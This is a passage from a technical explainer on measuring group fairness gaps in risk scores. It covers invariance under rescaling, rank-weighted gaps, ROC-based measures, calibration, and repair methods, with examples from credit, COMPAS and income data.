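The standardized mean difference, the usual effect size, removes the effect of units by dividing the mean gap by the standard deviation. Converting log-odds to credit points multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. A nonlinear transform changes them by different factors, so the effect size changes.

The table shows the result for the invented groups. The standard deviation here is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances.

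| Scale | Area gap and mean gap | Standardized mean difference | Largest CDF gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s^0.5 | 0.133 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| s | 0.167 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| s³ | 0.150 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| s⁹ | 0.082 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Credit points | 43.3 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| log(−log(1 − s)) | 0.693 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Standardizing makes the numbers vary much less under these mild transforms, but harsher ones can still shrink the standardized difference. A scale that rises almost entirely at a score of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.08, and moving that point closer to zero reduces it further. Yi Chang (2021), in *Test scores' robustness to scaling*, notes more generally that comparing standardized scores still assumes that equal differences mean the same thing all along the scale.

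### Evidence from school tests

How much a change of scale affects gaps in real scores depends on the scores' distributions. Economists have tested this most thoroughly on the gap between Black and white pupils in the United States. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied reading scores from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), with 11,414 children, and from the children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY). In both surveys, the gap in published scores widens sharply between kindergarten and third grade.

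For each grade, Bond and Lang divided the difference in average scores by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade. They then searched by computer for order-preserving rescalings that would minimize or maximize the growth of this gap. For the CNLSY, whose test has whole-number scores, they let the distance between consecutive scores vary freely. The ECLS-K scores are nearly continuous, so they searched among sixth-degree polynomials and rejected any that did not preserve the order.

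| Survey | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K | Published | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| ECLS-K | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| ECLS-K | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| CNLSY | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| CNLSY | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| CNLSY | Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |

The extreme CNLSY scales are close to step functions, with long stretches in which extra marks barely raise the scaled score. Bond and Lang concede that such scales are probably implausible, so they also looked for more defensible ones, choosing those on which early scores best predict later ones. On the scale chosen this way, the ECLS-K gap is 0.50 at entry, 0.49 at the end of first grade and 0.73 in third grade, so all of the growth comes after first grade. In the CNLSY, the gap falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. That fall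 is less certain than it looks, because about 18 percent of the third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, and the kindergarten data can't be used to determine the right scale in that range.

In another calculation, they kept every child's rank in the ECLS-K as it was at kindergarten entry and changed only the spacing of the scores, from that of the entry test to that of the third-grade test. This change alone increased the gap by 0.09 standard deviations. With the third-grade ranks, the gap grew by 0.13.

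Yi Chang points out that Bond and Lang standardized each grade separately, which can itself widen or narrow the measured gap. Chang's software repeats the search with both years standardized together, and checks more strictly that each rescaling preserves the order of the scores.

Bond and Lang allowed any amount of distortion within the families they considered. In *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, a preliminary Federal Reserve staff paper, Nielsen (2015) asks how much distortion it takes to reverse a conclusion. Nielsen puts all scales on [0, 1] and defines the distance between two scales as the largest difference between the values they assign to the same score. For each permitted distance, Nielsen derives the scales that enlarge or shrink a mean gap the most. These scales consist of parts of the original scale, flat sections and sudden jumps.

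In the invented example, the worst scale within a distance of 0.1 has a jump at 0.5, where the CDF gap peaks, and raises the mean gap from 0.167 to 0.207. The opposite extreme is flat from 0.4 to 0.6, so that the largest gaps get no weight, and lowers it to 0.117. (Strictly increasing scales can come as close to these limits as one likes.)

Nielsen applied the method to pupils aged 15 to 17 in four national surveys, arranged in two comparable pairs. Gaps at a single date were fairly robust. No rescaling reversed the Black–white gap in mathematics in three of the surveys, and in the fourth it took a distance of about 0.34. Changes in gaps over time were often fragile. In one pair of surveys, a distance of about 0.1 was enough to reverse the direction of the change in the Black–white gap. In the other pair, a distance of 0.04 (about 0.18 standard deviations) was enough to reverse the change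 in the reading gap between pupils from high- and low-income households, but reversing the change in the Black–white mathematics gap took about 0.29. These thresholds are estimates from samples, and Nielsen gives no margins of error for them.

The reweighting formula accounts for the difference. At a single date, one group's CDF usually lies above the other's nearly everywhere, so no choice of weights can do much to the sign. The change between two dates is

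∫ (later CDF difference − earlier CDF difference) dT(s),

and its sign is safe only if the CDF difference has grown at every cut-off or shrunk at every cut-off. If it has grown at some and shrunk at others, as it often will when the overall change is small, the scale decides which of them prevail.

Nielsen's threshold for the Black–white mathematics gap, the distance needed to reverse its trend, fell from about 0.29 to about 0.06 when the scores in each survey were standardized separately.

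## Weighting cut-offs by the people who score there

The area gap depends on the scale because it spreads cut-offs evenly along the score axis, wherever the people happen to be. Becker and colleagues proposed moving the cut-offs along with the people. Pick a person at random from both groups together, use that person's score as the cut-off, and record the gap in positive rates. The average over all such picks is the rank-weighted gap:

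∫ |F_a(s) − F_b(s)| dF(s),

where F is the CDF of the pooled population. If group a makes up a share w of the people, F = wF_a + (1 − w)F_b. Each cut-off then counts in proportion to the number of people who score near it.

The proof of invariance takes two lines. Let S be the score of the person picked. After a change of scale the same person supplies the cut-off T(S), and

|F\*_a(T(S)) − F\*_b(T(S))| = |F_a(S) − F_b(S)|,

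because T moves the CDFs sideways without changing their heights. The gap is the same for every person picked, so the average is the same too.

For the two invented groups, the pooled density is (3 − 2s)/2 and the rank-weighted gap is

∫ s(1 − s)(3 − 2s)/2 ds = 1/6.

The weighted gap stays at 1/6 on the scale s^k for every k and on the log-odds scale, where the area gap was 1. The area gap is also 1/6 on the original scale, but only because group a's scores are uniform there, so spreading cut-offs evenly is the same as drawing them from group a.

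### An area gap between ranks

Becker and colleagues also prove that, for continuous scores, the rank-weighted gap is a Wasserstein-1 distance. Replace each score s by its pooled rank F(s), the share of the whole population scoring s or less. The distance between the two groups' distributions of ranks is

∫ |F_a(F⁻¹(r)) − F_b(F⁻¹(r))| dr,

with r running from 0 to 1. On this scale the pooled population is uniform, so evenly spread cut-offs and cut-offs drawn from the population are the same thing. The rank-weighted gap is therefore still an area gap, measured on a scale that every version of the score leads to. It is much the same scale that the Federal Reserve staff built to compare three credit scores.

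The theorem shows that the number is also the smallest average distance that one group's ranks must move to match the other's. In the example, group a's average pooled rank is 7/12 and group b's is 5/12, so b's ranks would have to rise by 1/6 on average.

Franks and Miroshnikov found that the theorem fails when scores tie. In their counterexample, two groups are equally large. Everyone in one group scores exactly 0, and the other group's scores are uniform on [0, 1]. Half of the cut-offs fall at 0, where the gap is 1, and the rest have an average gap of 1/2, so the rank-weighted gap is 0.75. The tied people all get a pooled rank of 0.5, while the others' ranks are spread from 0.5 to 1, so the distance between the groups' ranks is only 0.25. They repair the theorem by defining a person's rank as the share of people who score strictly lower, which moves the tied group to rank 0 and makes the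 distance 0.75. The rank-weighted gap was invariant even before this repair, because the proof of its invariance also holds when scores tie.

Weighting cut-offs by the number of people who score there is only one option. For lenders that use only some cut-offs, Franks and Miroshnikov describe a version that weights percentiles of the pooled population unequally, which is also invariant to a change of scale. For the invented groups, the average gap is about 0.24 across cut-offs that accept between 20 and 40 percent of the pool, compared with 0.167 overall.

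Distances on the raw score scale are still used to train models. *findr* (2026), a method for credit-risk models, penalizes the Wasserstein distance between groups' scores. It can compute this distance exactly by sorting the scores, and the distance mostly changes smoothly as the model changes. Ranks are harder to train on because they change only when one person's score passes another's. Franks and Miroshnikov avoid this problem by replacing the steps in the CDFs with steep, smooth curves.

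### The chance that one group outscores the other

The AUC between groups is the probability that a random member of a outscores a random member of b, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(S_a > S_b) + ½P(S_a = S_b).

For continuous scores this is the area under the P–P curve, which was 2/3 in the invented example. The area is 2/3 because each score in b is distributed like the lower of two draws from a's distribution. A member of a therefore scores lower than a member of b only when their score is the lowest of three independent draws, which happens one time in three.

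If b's CDF is never below a's, the AUC determines the rank-weighted gap. The absolute value is then unnecessary, and the integral splits into two parts:

w ∫ (F_b − F_a) dF_a + (1 − w) ∫ (F_b − F_a) dF_b.

With continuous scores, ∫ F_b dF_a is the chance that a member of a outscores a member of b, which is the AUC. Two members of the same group are equally likely to be ahead, so ∫ F_a dF_a and ∫ F_b dF_b are both 1/2. The integral over a's scores is therefore AUC − 1/2. The integral over b's scores is 1/2 − (1 − AUC), which is also AUC − 1/2. The group shares add up to 1 and drop out, leaving

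rank-weighted gap = |AUC − 1/2|.

In the example this is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, whether group b makes up one percent of the population or most of it.

When the CDFs cross, the rank-weighted gap is larger than |AUC − 1/2|, because opposite advantages cancel in the AUC, as they do in the mean gap. Suppose that a is still uniform but each score in b is distributed like the median of three draws from a, so that F_b(s) = 3s² − 2s³ and b's scores cluster in the middle. A random member of b outscores a random member of a half the time, so the AUC is 1/2, but the rank-weighted gap is 1/16.

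One might expect group shares to matter here, since a's members and b's members supply different cut-offs. For two groups with continuous scores, they don't. Write D for F_a − F_b. Drawing every cut-off from a instead of from b changes the gap by

∫ |D| dD,

which is the total change in D|D|/2 from the bottom of the scale to the top. D is zero at both ends, so the total is zero. Becker and colleagues prove the same result, by another route, for groups whose CDFs are invertible on a shared interval.

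### When the mix of people matters

The rank-weighted gap can still change when the population changes, even if nobody's score in either group does. Ties are one cause. In Franks and Miroshnikov's example, if the group that scores exactly 0 makes up a share w of the population, the gap is (1 + w)/2, which is 0.55 when w is 0.1 and 0.95 when w is 0.9.

When cut-offs are weighted by everyone's scores, a third group can change the measured gap between a and b. Suppose that half of all applicants belong to a group c whose scores are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The average gap between a and b in that range is about 0.047, so their overall gap falls from 0.167 to 0.107. An auditor can avoid this by pooling only the two groups being compared.

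The same problem is harder to avoid when the audit concerns separation, which compares people with the same outcome. Becker and colleagues measure the gap between a's repayers and b's repayers, but they draw the cut-offs from everyone, including defaulters. If the invented CDFs describe repayers and all defaulters score uniformly between 0 and 0.2, the gap among repayers is 0.159 when 10 percent of borrowers default and 0.135 when 40 percent do. A recession could therefore lower the measured gap without changing any repayer's score, although Becker and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing populations and dates.

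The share of people who repay also affects how large the gap can get. For two whole groups with continuous scores, the rank-weighted gap cannot exceed 1/2, the value it takes when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. Becker and colleagues show that the gap among repayers can reach at most 1 minus half the share of people who repay, so if 80 percent repay, it can reach at most 0.6.

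### Measures built from ROC curves

Most ROC curves compare repayers with defaulters. The area under such a curve, usually called the model's AUC, is the probability that a random repayer outscores a random defaulter. Two groups and two outcomes make four sets of people, and researchers have built fairness measures by comparing different pairs of these sets.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) includes the subgroup AUC, which compares the scores of the two outcomes within one group. Subtracting one group's AUC from another's can hide a difference if their ROC curves cross, because the areas on either side of the crossing offset each other. The Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA) avoids this by measuring the total area between the curves. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing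 Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) introduced it for models that predict how students will do.

Other measures compare people across groups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) defines the xAUC as the probability that a repayer in one group outscores a defaulter in the other. An auditor calculates it in both directions and takes the difference. Borkan and colleagues' average equality gap compares people with the same outcome in different groups and equals 1/2 minus an AUC between groups.

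All of these measures are invariant, because AUCs and ROC curves depend only on who outscores whom.

However, equal AUCs guarantee little. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that two continuous ROC curves with the same area under them are guaranteed only to meet somewhere between their ends. In their invented lending example, creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to outscore a bad borrower, but at a cut-off of 0.85 the lender rejects 30 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 60 percent in the other. At a cut-off of 0.72 these rates match, but the lender accepts about a quarter of the bad borrowers.

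### How a shift between groups escapes

Comparing ROC curves within groups has a more basic weakness, which remains even if the curves coincide everywhere. Suppose scores in group a have the CDF s² for repayers and s for defaulters. Suppose group b is a copy of group a with every score squared, so the CDFs become s for repayers and √s for defaulters. Squaring doesn't change anyone's rank within b, so both groups have the same ROC curve, each has a subgroup AUC of 2/3, and ABROCA is zero.

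A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would nevertheless accept 75 percent of group a's repayers and 50 percent of group b's. The xAUC reflects this difference. A repayer in group a outscores a defaulter in group b with probability 0.8, but a repayer in group b outscores a defaulter in group a with probability only 0.5.

ABROCA does not detect the shift because it stays the same under too many transformations of the scores. Each group's ROC curve uses only that group's scores, and any increasing transformation of those scores leaves it unchanged, even one that applies only to that group and moves all its members down the common ranking. The rank-weighted gap stays the same only when the same transformation applies to both groups' scores.

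Kallus and Zhou found this pattern in data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had called it biased because its error rates differed by race. The vendor replied, among other things, that the score was about equally accurate within each group. Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the data that gave higher scores to people it predicted were less likely to reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, so it looks slightly better for Black defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the Black defendant scored higher only 60.4 percent of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3 percent.

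Borkan and colleagues give a starker example from a model that scores online comments for toxicity. They tested it on 77,000 short sentences generated from templates. When they paired toxic and harmless sentences that both contained the word "homosexual", an early version of the model scored the toxic one higher in 98 percent of pairs. When they paired harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the toxic one scored higher in only 43 percent of pairs. A later version of the model raised the second figure to 91 percent.

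Becker and colleagues put the relationship into a theorem. Call the rank-weighted gap among people with the good outcome the true-positive gap, and the one among people with the bad outcome the false-positive gap. The sum of these two separation gaps is at least

c × (ABROCA + the area between the two cross-group ROC curves + two terms for how well the score separates the groups within each outcome),

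where c is half the population share of the smallest of the four sets of people. If both separation gaps are zero, both ROC measures must be zero too. The converse fails, because both ROC measures are also zero whenever every repayer outscores every defaulter, however much the two groups' repayers differ. The theorem says less about gaps that are merely small, since c can never exceed 1/8. If b's defaulters are 2 percent of the population, c is 1/100, and a small separation gap puts almost no limit on the ROC measures.

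Their synthetic test shows that even the cross-group curves can fail to show a gap. They drew repayers' scores from normal distributions with mean r for group a and 1.2r for group b, and with variances proportional to r. Defaulters' scores stayed centred on −1 for group a and −1.3 for group b. As r increases, the scores of the two groups' repayers move further apart, but they also rise further above the scores of all the defaulters. Once nearly every repayer outscores nearly every defaulter, all the ROC curves run along the top of the graph and the areas between them shrink towards zero, even though the true-positive gap keeps growing.

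Whether this is a failure of the ROC measures depends on how the score is used. If the scores of repayers and defaulters no longer overlap, a lender can accept every repayer in both groups and no defaulters. Borkan and colleagues discuss a similar shift, where every subgroup AUC is 1.0 and the average equality gap is 0.42, and say that it may not be a problem in every application. Such a shift would matter to a lender that sets a much higher cut-off or uses the score to set interest rates.

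### Experiments on three datasets

Becker and colleagues tested their measures on three public datasets. All three authors work for SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that produces the kind of scores they propose to audit.

The COMPAS dataset has 7,214 defendants. Becker and colleagues used the tool's scores, whole numbers from 1 to 10, and reversed them so that higher is favourable. They compared Black with white defendants and tested each gap by shuffling the group labels 1,000 times to see how often a gap as large arose by chance. The true-positive gap was 0.161 and the false-positive gap 0.154, both entirely to the disadvantage of Black defendants and both significant (p < 0.01). The share of non-reoffenders who would pass the cut-off was therefore 16 percentage points lower for Black defendants, averaged over the cut-offs. ABROCA was 0.016, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.31), and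 the area between the cross-group curves was 0.273.

The tests matter because none of these gaps can be negative, so random noise in a sample does not average out to zero. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) reports simulations in which the model was equally accurate for both groups, yet the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) shows that tests can also miss real differences. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, a label-shuffling test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. With unbalanced groups or outcomes, the chance of detection was low even with 2,000 cases.

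The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 borrowers, and Becker and colleagues kept 30 percent of them for testing, which limits what the results can show. A logistic regression that used sex as an input had a rank-weighted true-positive gap of 0.083, almost entirely against women (p = 0.04). With evenly weighted cut-offs, the gap was 0.041 and not significant (p = 0.13). When they removed sex from the inputs, the rank-weighted gap fell to 0.048 and mostly favoured women. They present this as a reversal of the bias, but with p = 0.32 it could well be chance.

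The Adult dataset has 32,561 people, enough for every gap to be significant. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the groups are women and men. Becker and colleagues trained one logistic regression with sex as an input, one without it, and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. They measured the gaps on the 30 percent of people they held out from training.

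| Gap between women and men | Cut-offs | Logistic regression | Without sex | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive | Rank-weighted | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| True-positive | Evenly weighted | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| False-positive | Rank-weighted | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.143 |
| False-positive | Evenly weighted | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| Calibration | Rank-weighted | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
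| Calibration | Evenly weighted | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.138 |
| ABROCA | None needed | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| Cross-group ROC area | None needed | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.129 |

ABROCA is misleading here about the direction of the gap as well as its size. For all three models, 98 percent of the area between the ROC curves favours women, because the models separate high from low earners better among women. Yet for both logistic regressions, women have lower true- and false-positive rates than men at essentially every shared cut-off.

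For the first logistic regression, the weighting determines which error has the larger gap. The false-positive gap is larger with rank weighting (0.164 to 0.107), and the true-positive gap is larger with even weighting (0.161 to 0.118). Most people in the dataset have low scores, so rank weighting puts most of the cut-offs there. At a low enough cut-off, nearly all high earners of either sex pass, so the true-positive gap is small, while many low earners still score on either side of the cut-off. Even weighting gives more weight to high cut-offs, where the false-positive gap is small because few low earners of either sex pass.

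The weighting can also change how models compare. Becker and colleagues measure a calibration gap by comparing, at each score, the share of women and the share of men who actually earn more than $50,000. XGBoost's gap is clearly larger than the first logistic regression's with even weighting (0.138 to 0.105), but slightly smaller with rank weighting (0.050 to 0.052). The difference with rank weighting is too small to recommend XGBoost, but it means the logistic regression's advantage comes from parts of the scale where few people score.

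## What calibration does to the gaps

If a calibrated model gives 100 borrowers a score of 0.6, about 60 of them repay. Calibration depends on the values of the scores, not only their order, so a change of scale generally destroys it. Calibrating a model may also change the gaps between groups, depending on which gap is measured and whether everyone's score passes through the same function.

### Calibration error and sufficiency

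Suppose a model gives only the scores 0.2 and 0.8, and exactly 20 and 80 percent of the people with those scores repay. Squaring turns the scores into 0.04 and 0.64. Nobody changes rank and no distance between CDFs changes, but the repayment rates are still 0.2 and 0.8, so each score is now 0.16 too low.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define two averages that respond differently to this. The calibration gap is

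E|S − P(Y = 1 | S, group)|,

the average distance between a person's score and the repayment rate of people in the same group with that score. The sufficiency gap is

E|P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, group)|,

which compares the repayment rate of everyone with that score to the rate in the person's own group. The first formula uses the score as a number. The second uses it only to pick out who has the same score as whom.

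That is why sufficiency survives a change of scale. A strictly increasing T never merges two scores, so the people with T(S) = T(s) are exactly the people with S = s. For each group g,

P(Y = 1 | T(S) = T(s), g) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, g),

and the same is true of the two groups together. Both terms of the sufficiency gap keep their value for every person, so the average does too. The proof never uses the order of the scores, so it also covers the shuffles that could change the largest CDF gap.

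Now suppose that the scores of the two invented groups are calibrated in both, so that half of group a and a third of group b repay. The sufficiency gap is zero on every scale. On the scale s^k, the calibration gaps within the groups are

|1/2 − 1/(k + 1)| for group a and |1/3 − 2/((k + 1)(k + 2))| for group b.

With k = 2, both are 1/6. With k = 3, they are 0.25 for a and 0.23 for b, and with k = 0.5, 0.17 for a and 0.20 for b. The scale therefore affects which group's scores look worse calibrated, even though the ranking and the outcomes stay the same.

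Auditors usually estimate calibration error by sorting people into bins. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) defines the expected calibration error (ECE) using bins of equal width. The ECE is the average absolute difference between the model's mean confidence in a bin and the share of correct predictions there, weighted by the number of people in each bin. A change of scale moves people between equal-width bins. Bins that hold equal numbers of people keep the same members, apart from ties, but the error inside each bin still changes.

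### What calibration fixes

On a calibrated scale, a group's average score equals its repayment rate. The gap between the invented groups' average scores is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, whichever calibrated model a lender uses. Calibration fixes the size of this gap, which a change of scale could otherwise alter. This is one reason to treat a calibrated probability as a meaningful unit.

Calibration does not determine the invariant gaps. Liu and colleagues mention a pathological score that gives everyone the average outcome of their group. In this example, that score is 1/2 for everyone in group a and 1/3 for everyone in group b. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the mean gap and area gap are still 1/6. But a cut-off of 0.4 would accept all of group a and none of group b, so the largest CDF gap is 1, compared with 0.25 for the original scores.

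Many models come out roughly calibrated by group without any special effort. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the loss is squared error, neither the calibration gap nor the sufficiency gap can exceed

4 × √(excess loss),

where the excess loss is measured against the best possible prediction from the person's data and group together. An excess loss of 0.0001 keeps both gaps below 0.04. They also found that ordinary trained models came fairly close to both properties on the Adult income data and on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, even when the model did not use the group attribute.

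Changing the scale changes the excess loss but not the sufficiency gap, so the bound on that gap can use whichever scale gives the lowest loss. If the invented scores are the best possible predictions, squaring them creates an excess loss of 1/30 and raises the bound to 0.73, which is too large to be informative. On the original scale, the excess loss and the bound are both zero, so the squared scores satisfy sufficiency exactly.

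### One calibrator for everyone

A firm can calibrate a finished model by fitting a function from its scores to observed outcome rates. Platt scaling, a standard method, passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve. Applied to log-odds, it is

T(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α × log(s/(1 − s)) + β))).

The method multiplies the log-odds by α, adds β, and converts the result back to a probability. With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is the special case in which β is 0 and α is 1/τ, where τ is the "temperature". A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident. (Two other common methods, isotonic regression and histogram binning, can give different scores the same value, so they are merging maps.)

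If α is positive, Platt scaling is strictly increasing. Applying it to everyone is therefore a change of scale, which leaves all the invariant gaps the same but changes the area gap and mean gap. For the invented groups, the area gap is 1 − π/4 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1/2 − π/8 at a temperature of 2.

| Temperature | Area gap and mean gap | Largest CDF gap | Rank-weighted gap | AUC between groups |
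|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

A firm that corrects an overconfident model with a temperature of 2 could therefore report that its area gap had fallen by more than a third. The correction may well be right, but it does not change how any member of b ranks against any member of a.

Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *FairCal* about face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They write that if the original scores are biased, the scores from a shared calibrator remain "equally biased". They are right about error rates if the cut-off is converted along with the scores, because a cut-off of s on the old scale accepts the same pairs of photographs as T(s) on the new one. The claim does not hold for measures that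 average the scores themselves.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) uses one such measure, a version of equalized odds for probabilities. It requires both groups to have the same average score among repayers and the same average score among defaulters. A shared calibrator can break this condition, because averages that are equal on one scale may differ on another. If the groups have the same CDF among repayers and the same CDF among defaulters, those CDFs will still match after a shared calibrator is applied.

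### Three or more classes

When a model predicts more than two outcomes, such as repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting, temperature scaling raises each of a person's class probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature τ of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. The new probability of one class also depends on how the remaining probability was split among the other classes, so no single increasing map gives it from that class's original probability alone.

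Take one borrower with probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0) and another with (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). The first is more likely to repay on time, by 0.50 to 0.45. Squaring and renormalizing leaves the first borrower's probability at 0.50. For the second borrower it gives

0.45²/(0.45² + 0.275² + 0.275²) = 0.57,

so the second borrower now ranks higher. The new probability of a class depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the other classes. With only two classes there is nothing to divide, because the other class must have probability 1 − p.

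Brahmbhatt and colleagues value temperature scaling because it leaves each person's most likely class, and so the model's accuracy, unchanged. But a fairness gap depends on the order among people, which temperature scaling can change. Suppose everyone in group a has the first borrower's probabilities. In group b, half have the second borrower's and half have (0.45, 0.55, 0). At first everyone in a outscores everyone in b on repaying on time, so the largest CDF gap and the AUC between groups are both 1. Squaring and renormalizing, which applies the same temperature to everyone, leaves group a at 0.50 but moves half of b up to 0.57 and the other half down to 0.40. The largest CDF gap and the AUC both fall to 0.5.

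### A separate map for each group

With two outcomes, the guarantee fails as soon as the groups get different maps. Let T_a and T_b be continuous and strictly increasing, with the same range. The difference between the CDFs at a new score t is

F_b(T_b⁻¹(t)) − F_a(T_a⁻¹(t)),

which compares the groups at two different old scores. The new P–P curve is

F_b(T_b⁻¹(T_a(F_a⁻¹(u)))).

If the calibration maps are the same for both groups, the two maps in the middle cancel, leaving R(u). If they differ, members of one group move past members of the other in the ranking, and any of the otherwise invariant gaps can change.

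Why would anyone use different maps? Pleiss and colleagues give the usual reason for calibrating within each group. If a risk score of 0.6 meant one thing for Black defendants and another for white defendants, judges would have an incentive to take race into account when reading it. A single strictly increasing map cannot solve this problem. Write r_a(s) and r_b(s) for the two groups' outcome rates at an old score s. If T calibrates both groups, then

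r_a(s) = T(s) = r_b(s)

at every score that occurs in both, which means that sufficiency already held. Conversely, if sufficiency holds, the shared outcome rate itself is a single map that calibrates both groups, and it is a change of scale if it rises strictly with the score. Separate maps are therefore needed exactly when sufficiency fails.

A merging map can avoid this by discarding information. If the two groups have the same overall repayment rate, giving everyone that rate as their score calibrates both groups, no matter how badly sufficiency failed before.

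Calibrating the groups separately can widen a gap or narrow it, depending on which way the old score was wrong. Suppose the invented scores are calibrated in group a, but members of b with a score of s repay at the lower rate s². Calibrating b squares its scores, so its CDF becomes 2√t − t, which exceeds group a's by 2√t − 2t. The largest CDF gap doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If members of b instead repay at the higher rate √s, calibration raises their scores and the largest gap falls to about 0.13. That gap occurs at a low cut-off, with a larger share of b than of a scoring above it.

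Brahmbhatt and colleagues propose "dual temperature scaling", which fits a separate temperature to each group. With two outcomes, a temperature moves every score except 0, 0.5 and 1, so decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same, but decisions at other cut-offs can change a great deal. If group b alone gets a temperature of 0.5, the gap in positive rates at a cut-off of 0.5 is still 0.25, but the gap at 0.8 falls from 0.16 to 0.09 and the gap at 0.2 rises from 0.16 to 0.36. Unchanged accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is therefore little evidence of how the scaling affects a lender that uses another cut-off.

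When repayment rates differ and prediction is imperfect, group-wise calibration also conflicts with separation, as the theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola implies. An identity that Pleiss and colleagues use for a calibrated group with repayment rate μ shows why:

μ × (1 − repayers' average score) = (1 − μ) × (defaulters' average score).

In the calibrated version of the example, repayers average 2/3 in group a and 1/2 in group b, while defaulters average 1/3 in a and 1/4 in b. If both averages were the same across groups but the repayment rate μ differed, the identity could hold in both groups only if repayers averaged 1 and defaulters averaged 0, which is perfect prediction. A score that satisfies separation still satisfies it after any one calibrator is applied to both groups. So if repayment rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no shared change of scale can calibrate such a score in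 both groups, and calibrating each group with its own map breaks separation.

### Matching the distributions on purpose

Some fairness methods use group-specific maps to remove gaps. In the example, the simplest way to do this leaves group a's scores unchanged and passes each group b score through b's own CDF, 2s − s². Group b's scores become uniform, like group a's. The largest CDF gap falls from 0.25 to 0 and the AUC between groups falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the ranking within each group stays the same.

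If the original scores were calibrated, the new scores are not. Among people with a new score of 0.5, half of those in group a repay, but only 29 percent of those in group b do. The calibration gap within b is 1/6. The sufficiency gap rises from zero to 1/12, whereas any shared change of scale would have left it at zero.

Moving only one group puts all of the adjustment on its members. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, move both. Their full repair keeps each person's percentile u within their own group and assigns the score

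w × F_a⁻¹(u) + (1 − w) × F_b⁻¹(u),

where w is group a's share of the people. With equal group sizes, the median member of a drops from 0.50 to 0.40 and the median member of b rises from 0.29 to 0.40. This is an optimal transport method: it carries both distributions to a common one in between while moving the scores as little as possible.

A firm can also repair the scores only partway. If each new score is a weighted average of the old score, with weight 1 − λ, and the fully repaired score, with weight λ, the area gap is multiplied by 1 − λ. In the invented groups, a half repair cuts the area gap from 1/6 to 1/12 and the largest CDF gap to 0.129, slightly more than half its old value.

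The full repair produces the same ranking on every scale, because it orders everyone by percentile within their group. A partial repair can produce different rankings on different scales, because it averages scores, and averages depend on the scale. On the log(−log(1 − s)) scale, where b was behind by the same amount at every percentile, a half repair leaves a largest CDF gap of 0.127 instead of 0.129. The difference is small, but "half repaired" describes a specific ranking only if the firm also states the scale.

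Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues extend the method from gaps among everyone to gaps among people with the same outcome. They prove that the average gap in true-positive rates, taken over evenly spread cut-offs, is a convex function of λ, so a simple search can find the best amount of repair. On income data with race as the group attribute, repairing a logistic regression with the best λ, about 0.73, cut this average from 0.219 to 0.025 and the largest gap at any cut-off from 0.430 to 0.068. Full repair, equivalent to the earlier method of Jiang and colleagues, did nearly as well on average (0.028) but left a largest gap of 0.129, because matching the score distributions of whole groups does not match those of their high earners.

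The repair lowered the logistic regression's overall AUC from 0.834 to 0.816. Strictly increasing group maps cannot change the AUC within a group, so any loss they cause comes from comparisons between high earners in one group and low earners in the other. Repair did not always help. With sex as the group attribute and a support vector machine, another type of classifier, repair aimed at equalized odds reduced the average gap only from 0.035 to 0.032, and the largest gap rose from 0.077 to 0.079.

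### Calibrating face matches by group

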